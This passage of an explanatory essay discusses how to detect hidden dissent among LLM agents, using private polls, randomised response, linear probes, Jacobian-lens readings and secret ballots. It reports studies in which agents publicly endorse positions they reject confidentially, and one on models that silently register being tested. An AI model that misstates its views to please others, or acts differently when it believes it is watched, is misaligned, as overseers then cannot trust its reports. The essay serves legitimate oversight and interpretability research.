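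How much the agents knew before the discussion did not predict how well they resisted. Two models each answered 85% of one question set correctly at the start, but with three planted agents, one ended on the false answer for 25% of the facts it had known and the other for 80%. Being in a larger group did not protect agents either. With one planted agent, ordinary agents ended on the false answer 39.3% of the time in a group of ten and 45.6% of the time when alone with the planted agent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

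If an organiser polls such a group late, most agents may endorse a claim that almost none of them held at the start. If the agents also think that the others endorse it, the two-question test will classify the claim as popular. Polling earlier would help, since about 80% of the eventual change in Huang and colleagues' runs had happened by the fourth round. The organiser could also ask a fresh copy of each agent, with the same instructions but no memory of the group.

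A fresh copy's answer to a factual question can be checked against the truth, but its opinion of the sign-off line cannot. If fresh copies call the line useless and experienced reviewers endorse it, the reviewers may have been worn down by repetition, or they may have seen the line prevent a mistake. An organiser would have to ask the reviewers why they endorse it and check their reasons against the logs. The study also involved no norm or penalties, and its planted agents were far more persistent than a typical supporter of a rule.

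### Agents that comply and keep their view

Private polls are most useful when agents go along with the group in public but hold a different view in private, and other studies have found this pattern. In Baltaji and colleagues' experiment, groups of five agents answered survey questions privately, debated them and answered again privately. In groups where one agent disagreed with the other four, 46.5% of the lone dissenters returned to their original answer after the debate. These agents had voiced a different answer during the debate in about 43% of cases on average. In groups split three to one to one, only about a quarter of the lone dissenters kept their original answer, so the debates also changed private answers.

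A more recent paper, *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026), isolates the effect of the audience. Two agents spent five rounds discussing a promotion, the endorsement of a bill or the submission of a manuscript. Each agent had a role that gave it reasons to prefer one side. At every turn, an agent gave a confidential response and then a public one, both based on the same history, and the other agent saw only the public one. The prompts never told the agents to agree or to persuade. Some runs added a fact that gave one agent a reason to avoid open disagreement, for example that it owed the other a favour or would soon depend on it.

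The targeted agent's public and confidential positions differed in 2.8% of turns without such pressure and in 39.9% with it. When the agent was instead given a relationship that supported its own position, they differed in 0.5% of turns, so extra social detail alone was not enough to make the two answers differ. In one promotion case, the agent said confidentially that it had sided with the committee out of regard for its sponsor, and that the evidence for promotion was still insufficient.

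The ten models varied widely. When the pressure came from past events, Gemini 3.1 Pro's public and confidential positions differed in 92.0% of turns and Claude Opus 4.6's in 9.3%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's differed in 30.7% of turns when the pressure came from the past and in none when it came from an anticipated future. A low figure does not necessarily mean that a model is candid, because an agent that gives in both publicly and confidentially also has matching answers. The two cases call for opposite responses from an organiser.

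Dissent can also stay hidden if agents say nothing. At each step of Yang and colleagues' town hall meeting on a solar panel mandate, every agent recorded its opinion, how much support it thought that opinion had in the room, the social risk of voicing it and whether it wanted to speak. The researchers combined low perceived support and high risk into a score from 0 to 1. A rise of 0.1 in this score multiplied the odds of wanting to speak by about 0.24, which would lower a 50% chance to about 19%. However, the agents gave the risk estimate and the wish to speak in the same reply, so they may simply have made the two consistent. Yang and colleagues also did not measure whether agents publicly agreed with views they privately rejected. But if agents do fall silent in this way, a transcript without objections is weak evidence that nobody objects.

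Hu and colleagues used behaviour to test whether a norm had taken hold. Groups of ten played ten rounds of a public goods game, and some groups included one or two of the programmed players that always gave everything. Without them, contributions tended to fall over time. One was enough to stop the fall, and two made contributions rise. The researchers then moved each agent to a single round with nine strangers, keeping only a summary of its beliefs from the earlier game. Agents from groups with generous players did not give significantly more than agents from groups without them. The main exception was GPT-4.1, which gave more if it had played with two generous players and everyone's contributions had been public.

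Hu and colleagues also read the agents' written reasoning. Words about self-interest and risk became significantly rarer in groups with generous players, while words about cooperation and trust barely changed, which they take as a sign that the agents complied without adopting the norm. But the differences were tiny (risk words fell from 0.83 to 0.80 per 100 characters), so the move to strangers is better evidence. The organiser could test the reviewers in a similar way, by moving a copy of each one to a team with no history and no ratings and checking whether it still marks down authors who omit the line. This would supplement a private question by showing what an agent does when the group's pressure is gone.

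Huang and colleagues relate their opposite result to research on people, in which majorities mostly produce outward agreement and persistent minorities change private judgement more than public behaviour. The kind of pressure may also matter. In Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues' scenarios, disagreement threatened the agent's standing, but the added facts gave the agent no reason to think better of the promotion or the bill. In Huang and colleagues' discussions, disagreement carried no penalty, and the agents kept reading confident claims about a fact. Reviewers who both enforce and praise a sign-off line would exert both kinds of pressure, so agents might comply at first and come to agree later.

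### Protecting each answer

If a reviewer expects supporters of the norm to see its reply and mark it down, asking in a separate call does not help much. Randomised response, a survey method that Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for sensitive questions, hides the meaning of each answer. A random draw gives the respondent the statement "The line should go" with probability p and "The line should stay" otherwise. The respondent says only whether it agrees, and whoever collects the answers does not learn which statement it got, so a "yes" could come from an opponent or a supporter.

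The organiser can still work out the total. If π is the share of agents that want the line to go, the expected share of yes answers is

λ = πp + (1 − π)(1 − p),

because opponents agree with the first statement and supporters with the second. Solving for π gives

π = (λ + p − 1) / (2p − 1).

Suppose 80% of the agents are opposed and p is 0.75. Then λ = 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65, and an organiser who sees 65% yes answers calculates π = (0.65 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.5 = 0.8. The formula fails at p = 0.5, because about half the answers would be yes whatever the agents thought.

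The protection has a price in accuracy. The standard error, which is roughly how far the estimate typically falls from the truth, is

√(λ(1 − λ)/n) / (2p − 1)

for n agents. With 100 agents it is about 9.5 percentage points, compared with 4 for a direct poll. The 95% range around an estimate of 80% runs from about 61% to 99%, so the organiser could not be confident that 71 opponents exist. With a direct poll, the range would be about 72% to 88%. These figures treat the 100 agents as a sample from a larger population. If they are the whole group and answer consistently, a direct poll has no sampling error at all, while the random draws still leave an error of about 8.7 points.

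The method is close to useless for the eight reviewers in the original example. The standard error is about 34 points, and if only one reviewer says yes, the estimate is −25%.

Raising p to 0.9 cuts the error for 100 agents to about 5.5 points, but makes each answer more revealing. At p = 0.75, an opponent is three times as likely as a supporter to say yes, and at 0.9 it is nine times as likely. Asking every agent four times with fresh draws also reduces the error, but repetition gradually weakens the protection. At p = 0.75, an opponent is 81 times as likely as a supporter to say yes all four times. Someone who already knows that most agents object learns less from a single answer. With 80% opposed and p = 0.75, a yes raises the chance that the agent is an opponent to 92%, and a no lowers it to 57%.

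In randomised response, a person uses a private random draw, for example with a spinner, to pick which statement to answer. It is less clear who should make the draw for an agent. A language model may not follow the stated odds, and its written reasoning may record which statement it picked. If the organiser's software makes the draw, the log will contain the statement next to the answer unless the software deletes it. Randomised response can therefore protect an agent from its peers, or from anyone who sees only the answers, but an agent that distrusts the organiser has no obvious reason to feel safer.

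### Does the question produce the answer?

An agent may have had no view about the sign-off line until someone asked. A language model will usually answer a yes-or-no question, and the organiser could mistake the answer for a view it already held. Mansuri and colleagues point out that private answers may reflect the context or the framing of the question. An organiser can offer "no view" as an option, ask several times in different words and count only the objections that an agent repeats each time. Asking about an invented rule that the group has never used would also help. If 30% of the agents object to that rule as well, 80% opposition to the sign-off line is weaker evidence of dissent than it seems.

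Asking agents in private does not always produce disagreement, though. In Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues' study, agents answered confidentially at every turn, and without social pressure these answers nearly always matched their public ones. If asking in private were enough to create dissent, the answers should have differed in that condition too.

Agreeable models may also supply the dissent they think the organiser wants. YS told agents to be completely honest because nobody else could see the response, which might suggest to them that an objection is expected. However, the prompts had already assigned the agents their private views, so the question mainly confirmed that they could report them. Huang and colleagues' evidence is more reassuring. Their question invited agents to disagree with the discussion if they wished, but most of those that had given the false answer gave it again, and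 only 9.1% returned to the true answer. The Gemma agents, however, changed their answers considerably under that wording, and it is hard to say whether they became more candid or only more obliging.

The organiser can measure how much the agents follow hints by telling half of the reviewers that the team is thinking of dropping the line and the other half that the team is proud of it, then asking both the same question. If 80% object in the first half and 75% in the second, the agents are probably not just following the hint. If 80% and 30% object, the poll has mostly measured agreeableness. The organiser can make a cleaner comparison by using the saved contexts to put both versions to the same agent at the same moment.

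The assurance of privacy is harder to make credible, because an agent has only the prompt to go on. In the experiments described here, the other agents could not see the private answers, but the researchers stored and analysed them. An agent that treats the organiser as its real audience might tailor its answer to the organiser. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues describe the confidential response as an output for a different audience that gives no special access to what the model believes.

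An organiser could test whether confidentiality matters by promising it to some reviewers and telling others that supporters of the line will read their replies. If the second group objects much less, the promise makes a difference. If both groups answer alike, the agents may not fear exposure or may not believe the promise, and the poll alone can't show which. Agents that remember earlier polls can better judge the promise, since they can see whether objectors' ratings fell afterwards.

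The published total can also expose individual answers. In a group of eight, a total of eight objections shows that every agent objected, even if the organiser has removed the names.

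## Reading an agent's attitudes from inside the model

An agent that guesses which answer the organiser wants can give that answer in private too. An organiser with access to the model's internals can partly avoid this problem by examining what the model computes before it writes anything.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and every layer of the model updates the list. These numbers are the model's activations. In the first layer they record little more than which token it is. After the last layer, the model multiplies them by a fixed matrix to get a score for each token in its vocabulary, and those scores determine what it writes next. In the layers between, the activations include intermediate results that never appear in the agent's messages.

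### Probes and lenses

A linear probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on activations. Suppose the organiser has activations from 500 agents that object to some rule and 500 that support it. A fitting procedure gives each number in the list a weight and adds an offset b, so that

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

tends to be positive for objectors and negative for supporters. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the list has only two numbers, with weights 2 and −1 and an offset of −0.5. A new agent whose activations are 1.2 and 0.4 scores 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the probe classes it as an objector.

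The organiser needs labelled examples to train the probe, which finds only what the labels describe. It may also detect information that the model holds but does not use. Reported accuracy can also be too high. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, trained a probe to tell which of two replies people preferred. The first version of the paper reported 84.5% accuracy, but the test included examples derived from the probe's training pairs. Once Kirin kept the pairs separate, accuracy fell to about 61%, compared with 50% for guessing.

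Lenses can read a model's activations without labeled data. The logit lens multiplies the activations from a middle layer by the model's final matrix, as if they had already passed through the remaining layers, and produces a ranked list of words. This works reasonably well in late layers but poorly in earlier ones, which store information in a different format.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, designed the Jacobian lens to correct for the difference. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations at one token would alter the final-layer activations at that token and every later one. They averaged these effects over a thousand prompts, which gave one matrix J per layer (a matrix of derivatives like this is called a Jacobian). The reading of an activation h is then

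lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h)),

where W is the model's final matrix, norm is its usual rescaling step, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one. If J changes nothing, the formula gives the logit lens. The words at the top of the list are the ones that the activation would, on average, lead the model to say at some point, whether or not it says them this time.

One of their prompts asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. In the middle layers, the lens showed the word "spider", which was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider component of the activations with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, such swaps produced the matching new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. So the lens often picked out something the model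 used.

The lens uses one fixed matrix to stand in for everything the later layers do, which Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) analyse as a first-order approximation in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the lens works mainly on single tokens and only within a certain range of layers. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) tries to extend it to longer expressions, but adding these to the vocabulary would not show how the words in a reading fit together. For example, if the lens shows "pointless" and "line" for a reviewer agent, the agent may be objecting to the sign-off line or to a line of the code it is reviewing.

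Some computations also don't show up in the lens. When Gurnee and colleagues had a model continue a passage with regular line breaks, it broke its lines at about the right width, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers did appear when they asked the model how long the line was. A reviewer that has marked down hundreds of omissions might do so just as automatically, and the lens would then show nothing about the merits of the rule.

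### What agents keep when they give in

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou used the Jacobian lens to find out what agents still represent after they yield to a group. They first read the activations at the point where each agent stated its letter answer to a multiple-choice question. To test whether this could detect disagreement, they had a coordinator order agents to report a particular letter whatever they thought. The lens ranked the agent's own answer first in none of 1,000 cases, so reading at that point could not detect a disagreement that was certainly there.

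They then asked two-step questions, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, and read the unspoken link (Spain) instead of the answer. They kept only the facts that a model got right both step by step and as a whole, 3% to 9% of a public collection of 45,595.

An agent first answered alone. One, three or five scripted peers then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and a moderator asked the agent to answer again. The peers' answer always came from another true fact with a different link. Ni and Zou measured how often the original link was among the lens's top 100 words, out of a vocabulary of at least 128,000, when the agent began its second answer. The reading is this rate minus the rate for an unrelated link taken from another question, so 0 means the original link appeared no more often than the unrelated one.

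Ni and Zou also pre-registered their tests. Before testing each model, they fixed the layers, question categories and hypotheses in a file they did not edit afterwards, so they could not later pick whichever layers looked best. They did change the rule for choosing layers from one model to the next, and recorded why.

All four models were open-weight, so anyone can download them. The table gives the results with three peers, both when agents could see their own earlier answer and when the researchers had replaced it with "(answer submitted)". The readings are for agents that gave in.

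| Model | Gave in, own answer visible | Gave in, own answer hidden | Reading, own answer visible | Reading, own answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

In the same layers, the logit lens hardly ever showed the original link in agents that had given in (0.06 at most). The link was usually some way down the Jacobian lens's list, though, and when Ni and Zou counted only the top 10 words, the reading fell to 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and to zero for the others. The Sagrada Familia question is not typical, because in three of the models no agent gave in on questions about capitals, and those models' results come from questions about birthplaces and universities.

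The hidden-answer test checked whether the model was simply recovering the link from its own earlier answer. All four models still represented the link with that answer hidden, so they could work it out again from the question while stating something else. Hiding the answer had a larger effect on conformity. Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of questions when it could see its earlier answer and on 89% when it could not. Llama gave in more often when it could see its answer, so the effect of showing agents their own record probably has to be tested model by model. If the reviewers behaved like Qwen, one that could reread its own objection to the sign-off line would be much less likely to give in.

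Agents that gave in also represented the link behind the peers' answer. In Qwen3.5-4B the reading for that link was 0.40, compared with 0.02 in agents that had only heard the wrong answer mentioned. On average, these agents carried traces of both positions, but Ni and Zou did not test whether a single agent held both at once. An organiser who reads a reviewer's activations could find signs of both objection and endorsement.

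Ni and Zou took agents that had given in and pushed their activations towards the abandoned link to see whether it still mattered. In Qwen3.5-4B, the share of agents about to state their original answer rose to 41%, compared with 8% when the push was towards an unrelated link. In Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 19% and 9%. The push had no effect in Gemma or Llama. Ni and Zou chose the best strength of push after seeing the results and describe this part as exploratory.

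#### What a reading of zero means

In another test, a coordinator required every agent to state a particular wrong link regardless of what it believed, and nearly all did. Compared with when the agent had answered alone, the reading for the original link fell from 0.73 to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B, and from between 0.48 and 0.79 to 0.04 or less in the other three models. An agent told what to say does not need to work out its own answer, so the original link may never arise inside the model. A positive reading is therefore informative, but a reading near zero does not show that the agent has changed its mind.

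Readings from inside a model can miss an objection, which is a serious problem for studying unpopular norms. If a prompt orders reviewers to mark down the omission of a line, their readings may show no objection even if each reviewer would call the line useless when asked. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) relies partly on such a null result. It looked for words related to falsity in the Jacobian lens while a model worked with a false statement in its prompt, and found no sign that the model thought the statement was false, which is weak evidence that the model believed it.

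Among Qwen3.5-4B agents that gave in at every round, the reading for the original link fell from 0.86 in the first round of pressure to 0.54 in the third. Readings taken after a group has been interacting for a long time might miss an objection that was clear at the start.

#### Failed tests and free debate

Several of Ni and Zou's tests failed or were uninformative. They predicted that agents that had already answered once would represent the link more strongly than agents that had not, but this held only for Gemma. They planned a version in which the link was a person, but it failed their checks during development and they never ran it. Another test compared two kinds of peer pressure, but in one, the peers spelled out the original link, which was enough to explain the difference.

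Ni and Zou also had three copies of each model debate freely, without scripted peers, to test whether a vote based on readings would be more accurate than a vote based on what the agents said. In the first round, the vote based on readings was less accurate in every model (0.71 against 0.76 for Qwen3.5-4B, for example). Later, Qwen3.6-27B's stated answers became much less accurate while its readings did not, but the agents had mostly switched to answers that no peer had given, and Ni and Zou could not explain why. Only Llama had enough agents that gave in during free debate to measure, and those 29 had a reading of 0.20.

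Readings are thus a poor way to pick the right answer to a factual question. But a vote on whether to keep a norm is meant to find out what the members want, so this result does not show whether readings would help there.

The lens can find "Spain" because the model has to represent the country to get to Madrid. The larger difficulty is that a reviewer can rate a change without ever working out whether the sign-off line should exist, so there may be no such judgment for the lens to find. Even a clear reading of "Spain" doesn't establish a belief, since the model may compute the premise without relying on it.

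### From facts to attitudes

Gurnee and colleagues may have come closest to reading an unspoken objection. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes on which people reasonably disagree, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. When it had a clear preference, they wrote the start of its reply themselves, choosing the option it did not prefer. Right after that choice, the word "BUT" appeared prominently in the lens. It was much weaker when the reply began with the preferred option, a factual error or a choice that was obviously wrong for some third person.

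In 88% of cases, the model then argued for the option the researchers had written in, and in almost all the rest it stopped. When they wrote in a factual error or a wrong third-person choice, it argued for that only 3% of the time. In its output, the model defended a position it would not have taken, while its activations showed some conflict. That resembles preference falsification, but there was no audience or pressure, and the researchers chose the words. "BUT" also does not show what the objection was. It might mark only a departure from what the model would usually write.

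In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) read preferences with a linear probe. They had each of two open-weight models choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks and used the choices to score 6,000 tasks. They then trained a probe to predict the scores from the model's activations at the end of each task description. On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was about 0.87 in Gemma 3 27B and 0.94 in Qwen 3.5 122B.

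The probe also tracked changes in preference. When the researchers added "you adore cheese" to the prompt, the probe's scores for tasks about cheese rose, in line with the model's choices. When Gemma chose between two tasks, pushing the activations for one up along the probe's direction and those for the other down could raise the chance of choosing the first from about 1% to 99%. This suggests that the probe had found something that drives choices.

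But the readings depended on the role the model was playing. By default, the probe scored harmless replies above harmful ones by 4.52 points. Under a prompt that gave the model an evil character, it scored harmful replies higher by 1.15. Gurnee and colleagues found a related effect in Sonnet 4.5, where the words "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked high in the lens as the model began to speak in character. If the reviewers' prompt casts them as strict compliance officers, a probe may read the officer's preferences, and the lens may show that the model is acting a part. An organiser probably needs the officer's preferences to predict how the group will behave, but would also have to read the model without the role to learn whether the prompt alone sustains the norm.

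Gilg and colleagues' probe also gave true statements higher scores than false ones. If nobody has checked a change, the line "checked for compliance" is false. The line could therefore get a low score because it is false, even if the reviewer thinks the rule is good.

A norm can also reach an agent as an instruction that conflicts with another. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave models a system instruction, from whoever deploys the model, and a user instruction that contradicted it. The conflict could be detected in a model's activations even when the model sided with the user. Pushing activations along directions taken from the probes raised compliance with the system instruction from 13% to 53%. Directions chosen mainly for how well they distinguished cases were poor at changing behaviour, so an accurate probe may not be detecting what drives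 an agent's conduct.

*Silent Arbitration* (2026) found that models given two incompatible instructions acknowledged the conflict in 72% of their answers to a direct question, but raised it unprompted in only 22% of their ordinary replies. For conflicts like these, asking the model privately may be easier than reading its internal states.

*Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to a group setting. Two copies of a model started on opposite sides of a subjective choice, such as a managerial dilemma, and argued for ten rounds. Each copy ended its turn by choosing an option, and the other copy did not see that decision. The researchers trained a linear probe on turns from before either copy had changed sides, to tell whether a copy agreed with its partner's last decision. They did this for three open-weight models, with up to 300 scenarios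 from each of five collections.

In individual conversations, the probe's score changed direction on more than half of the turns, while the agents' stated decisions seldom changed. When Simhi and colleagues averaged the score over many conversations, it usually followed the rise in stated agreement quite closely. In four of the fifteen combinations of model and collection, though, the average barely moved and the fit was poor. As a control, they trained probes on shuffled labels, and these fit clearly worse.

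They also compared agents that had just adopted their partner's view with agents that had agreed from the start. The two groups' scores were still distinguishable three turns after the change, although the gap narrowed with each turn. Agents apparently stated their agreement before their activations fully matched those of agents that had always agreed. If reviewers behave the same way, an organiser who reads their activations soon after they start to endorse the line might still detect the change.

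The probe's training labels came from the agents' stated decisions, so it detects whatever usually accompanies saying "I agree". If most of the agents in its training data had been falsifying their preferences, it would have learned to classify falsified agreement as agreement. None of these studies read an agent's attitude to a norm while other agents enforced it, but they make it plausible that a probe could learn to do so if its training labels came from somewhere other than the public conversation.

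### Counting dissenters with an imperfect probe

No one seems to have measured how often a reading of an agent's objection to a norm would be wrong. Results for other unspoken states are mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studied models that register that they are in a test without saying so. It used Jacobian-lens scores to predict whether a model would go on to emit a certain marker. The measure of success was the chance that a case with the marker scores higher than one without it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The median over four benchmarks was 0.531 with one list of words and 0.717 with an extended list, though results with the extended list ranged from 0.516 to 0.821.

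Suppose the organiser has something better, a probe that catches 80% of dissenters and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. In a group of 100 agents, 10 are hidden dissenters. The probe flags 8 of them and also 9 of the other 90, so it flags 17 agents and is wrong about more than half. If the organiser knows the two error rates, the group total can still be recovered. With π as the share of dissenters, the expected share of flagged agents is

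f = 0.80π + 0.10(1 − π),

and solving for π gives

π = (f − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10).

For f = 0.17, the answer is 0.07 / 0.70 = 10%. Randomised response uses the same kind of correction, but here the noise comes from the probe's mistakes instead of being added deliberately.

An unpopular norm would have far more dissenters than that. The table adds the case of 80 opponents among the 100 reviewers:

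| | 10 dissenters | 80 dissenters |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 8 | 64 |
| Wrongly flagged | 9 | 2 |
| Share of flagged agents that are dissenters | 47% | 97% |
| Share of unflagged agents that are dissenters | 2% | 47% |
| Corrected estimate for the group | 10% | 80% |

With 80 opponents, a flag is nearly always right, but an agent without a flag is almost as likely to be an opponent as a supporter. So in both groups, one of the two labels is right only about half the time, and the organiser cannot tell which one without first estimating the total number of opponents. Readings are better for estimating how many opponents a group contains than for identifying them individually.

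The group estimate is exact only on average. By chance, the probe will sometimes flag a few more or fewer agents, and each extra flag raises the estimate by about 1.4 points. The estimate for the 80 opponents would typically be off by about 5.5 points, so its 95% range would run from roughly 69% to 91%, which includes values below the critical mass of 71. The range would be wider if the probe's mistakes came in clusters, as they might among copies of one model.

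Using the wrong error rates distorts the estimate more. Suppose the probe flags 20% of non-dissenters in this group, but the organiser assumes 10%. If 10 of the 100 agents dissent, the probe flags 8 of them and 18 of the others, 26 in all. The corrected estimate is then 23%, more than double the true 10%. Reading more agents doesn't reduce this bias.

To measure the error rates, the organiser needs agents whose attitudes are already known. The organiser could assign objections in the prompt, as YS did, and count how many the probe detects. But an assigned objection may produce different activations from one that an agent arrived at itself, and Gilg and colleagues' results suggest that a change of role can also shift the readings. Kirin's lower accuracy is a reason to test the probe on rules and agents that were not used to train it. A sensible check is to compare the corrected estimate with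 a private poll of the same group. If the two differ widely, at least one of them is unreliable, though the comparison doesn't show which.

### Secrecy, access and consent

An agent that knows someone is reading its activations loses the protection of secrecy. It can decline a private question or answer "no view", and under randomised response it can deny that its "yes" meant opposition. But its activations can be read without its cooperation, and it could not reliably keep its objection out of the reading. When Gurnee and colleagues told models to ignore a concept while copying out an unrelated sentence, the concept appeared in the lens less often than when they asked the models to think about it, but it still appeared.

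The organiser can reduce the harm by having the software compute the group total and then delete the individual scores. Those scores are too unreliable to be of much use, but supporters of the norm who obtained them could punish dozens of reviewers based on bad guesses. However, agents cannot check that the scores have been deleted, so a reviewer that distrusts the organiser might comply more eagerly just because it knows that readings take place. The norm would then look more popular in public than before.

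Alternatively, the organiser could leave the working agents alone and read copies rebuilt from their saved text. The group would then carry on as usual, because nothing in the agents' context would mention the readings. But keeping the agents unaware of the readings makes the question of consent harder.

Readings also require the model's weights, the numbers set in training. Fitting a Jacobian lens involves running text through the model and tracing effects backwards through its layers. *U-Space* (2026) points out that the resulting matrix is specific to one checkpoint, or saved version, of a model. Ni and Zou got a reading of 0.105 for agents that had given in when they fitted the lens on the base version of Gemma, and 0.237 when they fitted it on the version they were testing. Training can also make such readings less reliable, so an organiser would have to measure the error rates again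 after each update.

Anthropic could run its experiments on Claude because it develops the model. An organiser who rents agents from several companies usually sees only their text, and would need each company to do the readings. A company could return a single corrected total for its agents without revealing its weights or individual scores, but the organiser would then have to trust the company's error rates. For most groups of agents, private questions will be the practical choice, with readings as an occasional check on agents that run on open-weight models.

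The last objection is that the agent has not consented to being read. One reply is that the organiser already reads everything the agent writes, and there is no good evidence that today's agents have an interest in keeping their activations private. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether their findings bear on subjective experience. But Gilg and colleagues say that whether models represent their circumstances as good or bad matters for AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that deserve moral weight. The objection gets stronger as the method improves, because an organiser who justifies a reading by saying that it reveals what agents really prefer cannot easily dismiss their preferences about being read.

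The organiser could easily tell agents about the readings in their prompt and let them refuse, but refusals would distort the count. If 30 of the 80 opponents refused and no supporters did, 50 of the remaining 70 agents would be opponents, and even a perfect probe would measure 71% opposition instead of 80%. The organiser should therefore publish the number of refusals with the estimate. An agent's consent may also be no more candid than its other answers, since a model inclined to please the organiser would presumably consent too.

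## Secret ballots among agents

An organiser can learn what the reviewers think of the sign-off line from private questions and internal readings, but the rule stays in force. Even after a poll finds that 80 of the 100 reviewers oppose it, the software still counts low ratings against authors who omit the line, and each opponent has to decide whether to be among the first to stop following the rule. A secret ballot can end the norm without any reviewer dissenting openly, if the organiser has promised to abolish the rule once more than half of the reviewers vote against it.

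Repealing a norm by binding ballot also takes fewer opponents than dropping it together. In the 100-agent model with a penalty of S = 10, 71 opponents have to drop the norm together before they benefit, but 51 votes are enough to repeal it. At S = 15, a joint move by all 80 opponents would fail, but repeal can still work because the result also binds the 20 supporters.

All of this depends on enforcement matching the result of the vote. Suppose the organiser announces that the line is optional, but reviewers can still lower a rating for any reason. The 20 supporters could keep marking down omissions and give untidy code as the reason. At S = 15, their ratings alone are enough to deter an opponent, so the old norm could persist after its repeal. The organiser could prevent this by stripping the line from each change before reviewers see it, so that they can't tell who left it out.

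### Votes that bind

In many experiments where agents make rules, their votes have no effect. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) mentions one system whose agents propose, justify and vote on laws that nobody applies. In Rehm's simulation, votes are binding. Five agents share a fishery for up to 12 rounds, and after each harvest they may propose laws written as short programs. Software tests each law on a copy of the game and reports the effects to the voters. If a majority approves, the law runs automatically in every later round, so no agent has to enforce it.

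When fish were plentiful, the share of runs in which the community lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5% to 75.0%, but the difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for Rehm's six comparisons. When fish were scarce, lawmaking made no clear difference. Agents often proposed to expel one member so that the others could live, but when the report on the law named the victim, only 1.6% of these proposals passed.

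Rehm then held one expulsion law fixed and changed when it would take effect. It passed 8% of the time when the report named the agent that would go at once, and 55% of the time when the removal would come only in a later crisis, so the report showed no victim. A gap remained even when voters could read the whole program, although most of them described the removal correctly. This suggests that in a vote on the sign-off line, the wording of the ballot could matter as much as the voters' views. The same repeal might pass as "authors may leave out the line" but fail if the ballot adds that reviewer 12 will lose the job of checking it.

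A binding ballot can also harm dissenters. A majority that can repeal a rule can usually pass one, so supporters who won a vote could make the penalty harsher or expel anyone who omits the line. Rehm's software rejected laws that created money from nothing but allowed laws that removed members. An organiser should decide in advance what a vote can change, and should probably not let votes change membership.

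A reviewer that proposes repealing a rule has dissented openly before the secret vote begins. The organiser can avoid this by putting every rule to a vote on a fixed schedule, so that nobody can infer from a vote on the sign-off line that a particular reviewer wanted one.

### What one sentence about secrecy changes

In an open vote, an opponent of the line has little to gain by voting honestly. Suppose repeal is worth 3 points to it. Its vote brings about the repeal only if the other 99 reviewers split 50 to 49 in favor of repeal. The chance of that is highest, at about 8%, when each of the others is equally likely to vote either way, so an honest vote is worth at most about 0.24 points. If supporters can take a quarter of a point from anyone who votes for repeal, the opponent does better to vote for the line. If all 80 opponents reason this way, the line could win by 100 votes to none.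 A secret ballot removes the penalty, so even a tiny chance of deciding the result is a reason to vote honestly.

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) tested whether models vote differently when others can see their vote. Each model played one member of a 20-member meeting that had to decide by majority whether to display an apple or a banana in a room. The prompt gave the model a private preference for one fruit and told it that all the colleagues it had informally asked preferred the other. A single sentence then told it either that the ballot was secret or that everyone would see its name and vote. The researchers ran each condition 120 times and swapped the fruits to cancel out any preference the models already had for one of them. They measured conformity as the share of votes that went to the colleagues' choice.

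When four colleagues disagreed with them, four of the six models conformed more often if the ballot was named. Llama 3.1 8B did not conform in any condition. GPT-5.1 barely reacted to a named ballot alone, but it conformed much more when the prompt added that the vote would count in its performance review, and more when the prompt said it would keep working with the same colleagues. The reviewers in the sign-off example have both ratings and lasting colleagues, so GPT-5.1's weak reaction to a named ballot alone would do little to reassure their organiser.

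The study is limited because it assigned the preference, represented the other 19 members only as a few lines of text, and gave nobody a way to punish anyone. The models also had no reason to doubt the sentence saying their votes were secret. The result shows that telling a model its vote is secret can change the vote, but not how an agent would vote after seeing earlier "secret" votes leak.

Secrecy does not remove every reason to follow the group. Social psychologists distinguish normative conformity, going along to fit in, from informational conformity, going along because the others may know better. Five of the six models followed their colleagues more often when the prompt said that the colleagues had looked at the room and noted its wall colour and lighting. Similarly, a reviewer that has heard its colleagues describe the line as a safeguard may vote for it in secret because they may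 know better.

Bito and colleagues also compared the two kinds of conformity inside Llama 3.1 70B. They recorded the model's activations just before it wrote its vote, and for each layer l they calculated

Δh_l = h_l(with the sentence) − h_l(without it).

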